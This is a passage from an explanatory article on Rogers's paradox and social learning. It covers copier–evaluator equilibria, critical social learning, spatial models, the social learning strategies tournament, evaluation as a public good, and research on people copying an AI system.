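|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 5 | 8 | 5 |
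| 25% | 5 | 7.5 | 5.6 |
| 50% | 5 | 6.7 | 5.8 |
| 75% | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 90% | 5 | 2.9 | 3.1 |
| Almost all | 5 | near 0 | near 0 |

Copying spreads until 75% of the population are copiers, because up to that point copiers earn more than evaluators. Everyone then earns 5 points, the same as if nobody had copied, a result known as Rogers's paradox.

The population is also right less often. If everyone evaluated, everyone would choose correctly, but at equilibrium only half the copiers choose correctly, so 62.5% of the whole population does. Copiers lose points through mistakes, but they save exactly as many by not evaluating.

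Members do better when evaluation takes fewer points. If it took 3 points instead of 5, everyone would end up with 7. Making copying easier doesn't help in the long run, because it only leads more members to copy.

When copying is free, the equilibrium share of copiers is

$$\frac{c-u}{c\,(1-u)}$$

where *c* is the cost of evaluating as a fraction of the benefit of being right, and *u* is the chance of a change. If the chance of a change falls from 20% to 2%, the share rises from 75% to 98%. Rogers's copiers each follow one random member, so there is no critical threshold. If they over-responded to majorities, the equilibrium share would be different, because lock-in would lower copiers' payoffs and give them a reason to evaluate. But people would respond to that reason only if they could tell that they were choosing badly.

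Rogers listed several things that the model leaves out: members may prefer to copy successful members, evaluators may improve on what they have copied, and members may decide how to learn by looking at how good the available information is. Most replies to the paradox add one of these.

Better ways of copying, such as following the majority of several people, change the copiers' payoffs but not the evaluators', as Kameda and Nakanishi point out in *Does Social/Cultural Learning Increase Human Adaptability?* As long as some members only evaluate, copying spreads until copiers earn no more than those members do. The population gains only if evaluators also benefit from copying, or if members with a better strategy replace them.

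### Copying first and checking afterwards

*Critical social learning* (Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda, 2007) proposes a strategy in which a critical social learner copies first and evaluates only if the copied behaviour proves unsatisfactory.

Suppose everyone in the example does this. Everyone was right in the last generation, so the copied choice is still right 80% of the time. In the other 20% of cases, the member notices the failure and loses 5 points by evaluating. Everyone ends up with the right choice and earns 9 points on average. In this population, someone who only copied would earn 8 points and someone who only evaluated would earn 5, so neither has an advantage. Enquist and colleagues find that critical social learning is stable unless copying is very inaccurate, the environment changes very quickly or copying loses a member many more points than evaluating does.

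The calculation assumes that members can check whether a copied choice is wrong without losing points. If each check takes away 2 points, a population in which everyone checks earns 7 points per member. Someone who copies without checking still earns 8, so unchecked copying spreads until about 62% of members do it and everyone earns 6. If each check takes away 2.5 points, everyone earns 5 again and the whole gain disappears. Critical social learning therefore works best where failures are obvious, as when a tool breaks, and helps less when a committee may not find out for years whether it hired the right person.

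Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky (2025), in *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction*, add an AI system that learns from the whole population and that anyone can copy without effort. In their simulations, about 58% of people had the right behaviour, the same share as when everyone evaluated for themselves. Making the system unavailable whenever people would do better to evaluate for themselves reduced their reliance on it but did not raise that share. Letting people reject the system's answer and then evaluate for themselves did raise it, though the population did less well if each use of the system also weakened a person's own ability to evaluate. The system could help much more if it learned about the world for itself, easily and reliably. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, a 2026 experiment with 1,155 people,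 found that machines can lastingly change how people solve problems. The machines discovered a strategy that people can easily learn and pass on but usually miss because it begins with losses.

### When everyone copies their neighbours

In Rogers's model, copying neither helps nor harms the population. Rendell, Fogarty and Laland (2009), in *Rogers' Paradox Recast and Resolved*, found that copying can do harm when members copy their neighbours and their offspring settle nearby. They simulated 6,400 individuals on a grid, each with eight neighbours. When the penalty for evaluating was large enough, copiers took over almost completely, even though the population did worse than one made up only of evaluators.

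This happens because copiers compete with evaluators only where the two meet. A copier next to an evaluator gets fresh information without having to evaluate, so it does better than the evaluator, and the border between the two groups moves into the evaluators' territory. Copiers far behind the border can copy only one another's outdated behaviour and do badly, but no evaluators are nearby to replace them. If a mutation produces an evaluator among them, the surrounding copiers benefit at once and outcompete it. When Rendell and colleagues made survival depend on payoffs, some populations died out.

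Where offspring settle matters more than whom members copy. When members copied their neighbours but offspring could settle anywhere, the results were the same as in a fully mixed population. A grid is an extreme case, and real populations fall between it and full mixing. Copying could raise the average payoff on the grid if there were few possible behaviours and evaluating them carried a very large penalty.

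Critical social learning usually solved the problem on the grid too. So did the reverse strategy of evaluating first and copying only if that fails, which Rendell and colleagues call conditional social learning. If the best behaviour varies from place to place, a neighbour's behaviour is often wrong for the copier, so critical learners often have to evaluate after copying. Evaluating first was then better over a wider range of conditions. Copying first typically took over once evaluating reduced fitness about ten times as much as copying did.

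### When to copy, and whom

Animals and people can also follow simpler rules, which biologists call social learning strategies. Some rules cover when to copy, such as when evaluating takes a lot of effort or when they are unsure, and others cover whom to copy, such as the majority, relatives or successful individuals. Jennifer Templeton and Luc-Alain Giraldeau found in 1996 that starlings judged a feeding site by other birds' successes and failures only when they could not easily get accurate information by trying it themselves. In experiments by Rachel Day and colleagues, monkeys learned from one another how to open difficult puzzle boxes, but there was no evidence that they did so with easy ones.

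Rules about when to copy can remove the paradox because they let the same individual benefit from both copying and evaluating. Rules about whom to copy are less reliable. According to Jędrzejewski and Hernández, a preference for copying successful individuals does not remove the paradox, because copiers' payoffs still depend on how many others are copying.

Researchers have described at least 26 rules for deciding when and whom to copy. *Feature-based reward learning shapes human social learning strategies* (2025) argues that a single process can explain many of them, in which people use rewards to learn which social cues to follow. If so, people who rarely find out whether copying worked may never learn when to stop copying.

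### The tournament

Rendell (2010), in *Why Copy Others?*, reports on a computer tournament designed to test far more strategies than theorists could analyse by hand. The organizers offered a prize of €10,000 and received 104 entries. Each entry was a set of instructions for agents that could choose among 100 behaviours with different payoffs, which changed from time to time. Most payoffs were low and a few were high. In each round, an agent made one of three moves:

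- Innovate: learn the exact payoff of a random behaviour it did not know.
- Observe: learn a behaviour that another agent was using, with some error.
- Exploit: use a behaviour it knew and collect the payoff.

An agent earned nothing in a round it spent on either kind of learning. Agents died at random, on average after 50 rounds, and those with higher average earnings were more likely to reproduce. The entries first competed in pairs, and then the best ten competed together under varying conditions.

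The winner was discountmachine, which Daniel Cownden and Timothy Lillicrap had entered. When it learned, it almost always observed instead of innovating. It also gave old information less weight. If a behaviour paid *w* when the agent last learned about it, *i* rounds ago, the agent expected it to pay

$$w\,(1-p)^i + \bar{w}\,\left[1-(1-p)^i\right]$$

Here *p* is the estimated chance that a payoff changes in any one round, and $\bar{w}$ is the estimated average payoff of all behaviours. If a behaviour paid 20, the average is 5 and *p* is 5%, the agent expects it to pay 14 after ten rounds and about 8 after thirty.

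Copying won even though it took as much time as innovating and often failed. In the first stage, 53% of observations taught the agent nothing new, mostly because it already knew the behaviour. But agents generally used the best behaviour they knew, so observers saw behaviours that others had already selected. With the tournament's distribution of payoffs, if a random behaviour has an average payoff of 1, the better of two averages 1.5 and the best of five about 2.3. When the organizers removed this selection, copying did poorly. Discountmachine also finished last among the ten finalists when the organizers made it innovate instead of observe.

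Success also depended on timing. Agents with successful strategies spent little time learning and did most of it just after their payoffs dropped, much as a critical social learner evaluates options after a disappointment. They could see what other agents were using, so they did not have to evaluate options from scratch.

In the tournament, higher-ranked finalists tended to earn lower average payoffs when the whole population used the same strategy. A population of pure copiers could keep its payoffs high only if copying errors sometimes introduced behaviours that nobody was using. Discountmachine still won without these errors when it competed against strategies that innovated. Rendell describes heavy reliance on copying as parasitic, and concludes that it can spread even when it lowers the population's average payoff.

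In a second tournament, agents could also improve behaviours they already knew. *The refinement paradox and cumulative cultural evolution* (Eriksson, Miu and colleagues, 2024) reports that payoffs rose as agents converged on a few highly refined behaviours, and that these conditions favoured blind copying. When a behaviour contains many people's improvements, someone starting from scratch is unlikely to match it.

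In *Flexible learning, rather than inveterate innovation or copying, drives cumulative knowledge gain*, the people who did best at solving complex real-world problems combined copying the current leader with ideas of their own. Those who almost always copied or almost always innovated had relatively little success. This is only a correlation, and better problem solvers may simply be better at both copying and innovating.

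### Evaluation as a public good

In the example for Rogers's model, the population's average earnings peak at 5.84 points, when about 46% of its members are copiers. Copiers still earn more than evaluators at that point, so copying keeps spreading. At 75% copiers, someone who switches from copying to evaluating still earns 5 points, but the remaining copiers together gain about 7.5 points per generation from the new information. Economists call something that benefits people who did not help produce it a public good, and the free-rider problem described earlier is typical of such goods.

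Paying evaluators can correct this. If each evaluator received about 1.8 points and every member contributed about 1 point to cover the cost, copying would stop spreading at 46% of members, and everyone would be left with 5.84 points. A committee could similarly pay a few members to study the options, preferably using different sources, and report to the rest.

Kameda and Nakanishi tested how people share the cost of information in an experiment with 300 students at Hokkaido University. In each of 60 rounds, students guessed which of two nests a rabbit was in and earned 30 yen if they were right. The rabbit moved in 20% of the rounds. Some students played alone, while others played in groups of six and saw three other members' previous guesses. Everyone could use a search machine that gave an imperfect clue. Some paid 15 yen per use, and others used it for free. Someone who relied on the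 machine alone was right 67% of the time.

When searching cost money, students in groups searched less often than those who played alone, and the gap widened over time. The proportion of searchers also varied less and less between groups, as would happen if the groups were approaching an equilibrium. Unlike in Rogers's model, group members earned more on average than lone players, but they were no more accurate overall. When searches cost money, group members seem to have gained by sharing the expense rather than by making better guesses.

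The evidence for higher earnings is weaker than it looks. The statistical test treated all the students as independent, although group members saw one another's guesses. Lone players may also have searched too much. A search cost them 15 yen and, on these figures, raised their chance of being right by 17 percentage points. That increase was worth about 5 yen, or about 13 yen if they kept using the clue in later rounds, so they would have earned more by searching less. In a group, other members could use the same clue, so a search could benefit the group overall even if the person who paid for it lost money.

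Kameda and Nakanishi then simulated populations in which members who went to the trouble of getting a clue could still follow others when the clue was weak. These populations did better than populations without copying at every setting tested, even when fewer than 5% of members sought clues. Rogers's evaluators gain nothing from copying because they always ignore what others do. Once evaluators can also use others' choices, the paradox disappears, although the free-rider problem remains.

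### Relying too much on others when evaluating is free

Individual and group interests can conflict even if evaluating takes no effort. In *Social information use and the evolution of unresponsiveness in collective systems*, Torney, Lorenzi and colleagues (2015) simulated groups tracking an environment that switches between two states. Each member has a noisy estimate of the current state and sees what several others are doing. It combines the two using an assumed probability that any other member is right. This assumption evolves over generations, as more accurate members leave more offspring.

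Suppose a member sees seven others choosing X and one choosing Y. If it assumes that each is right 60% of the time, it will choose Y only if its private evidence favors Y by more than 11 to 1. If it assumes 65%, the evidence must favor Y by more than 41 to 1. The calculation treats the seven choices as independent, because the member cannot tell whether the others copied.

A moderate amount of trust in others made the simulated groups more accurate, but evolution raised trust above the level that was best for the group. In a group that still responds well to changes, a member who trusts the others slightly more makes fewer mistakes of its own. This extra trust also makes the group slightly slower to notice a change, but nearly all of the harm falls on other members. As trust continues to rise, the group becomes less accurate. After the environment changes, members keep one another in the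 old state for some time and then switch suddenly, which Torney and colleagues compare to stampedes and market swings. With still more trust, the group would stop responding altogether and be right only half the time.

The result depends on selection acting only on individual accuracy. Members meet at random in the main simulations, so they cannot evolve traits that help their neighbours at their own expense. Groups of relatives, or groups that compete with one another, might evolve less trust. The model contrasts with the experiments mentioned earlier, in which people copied too little for their own good.
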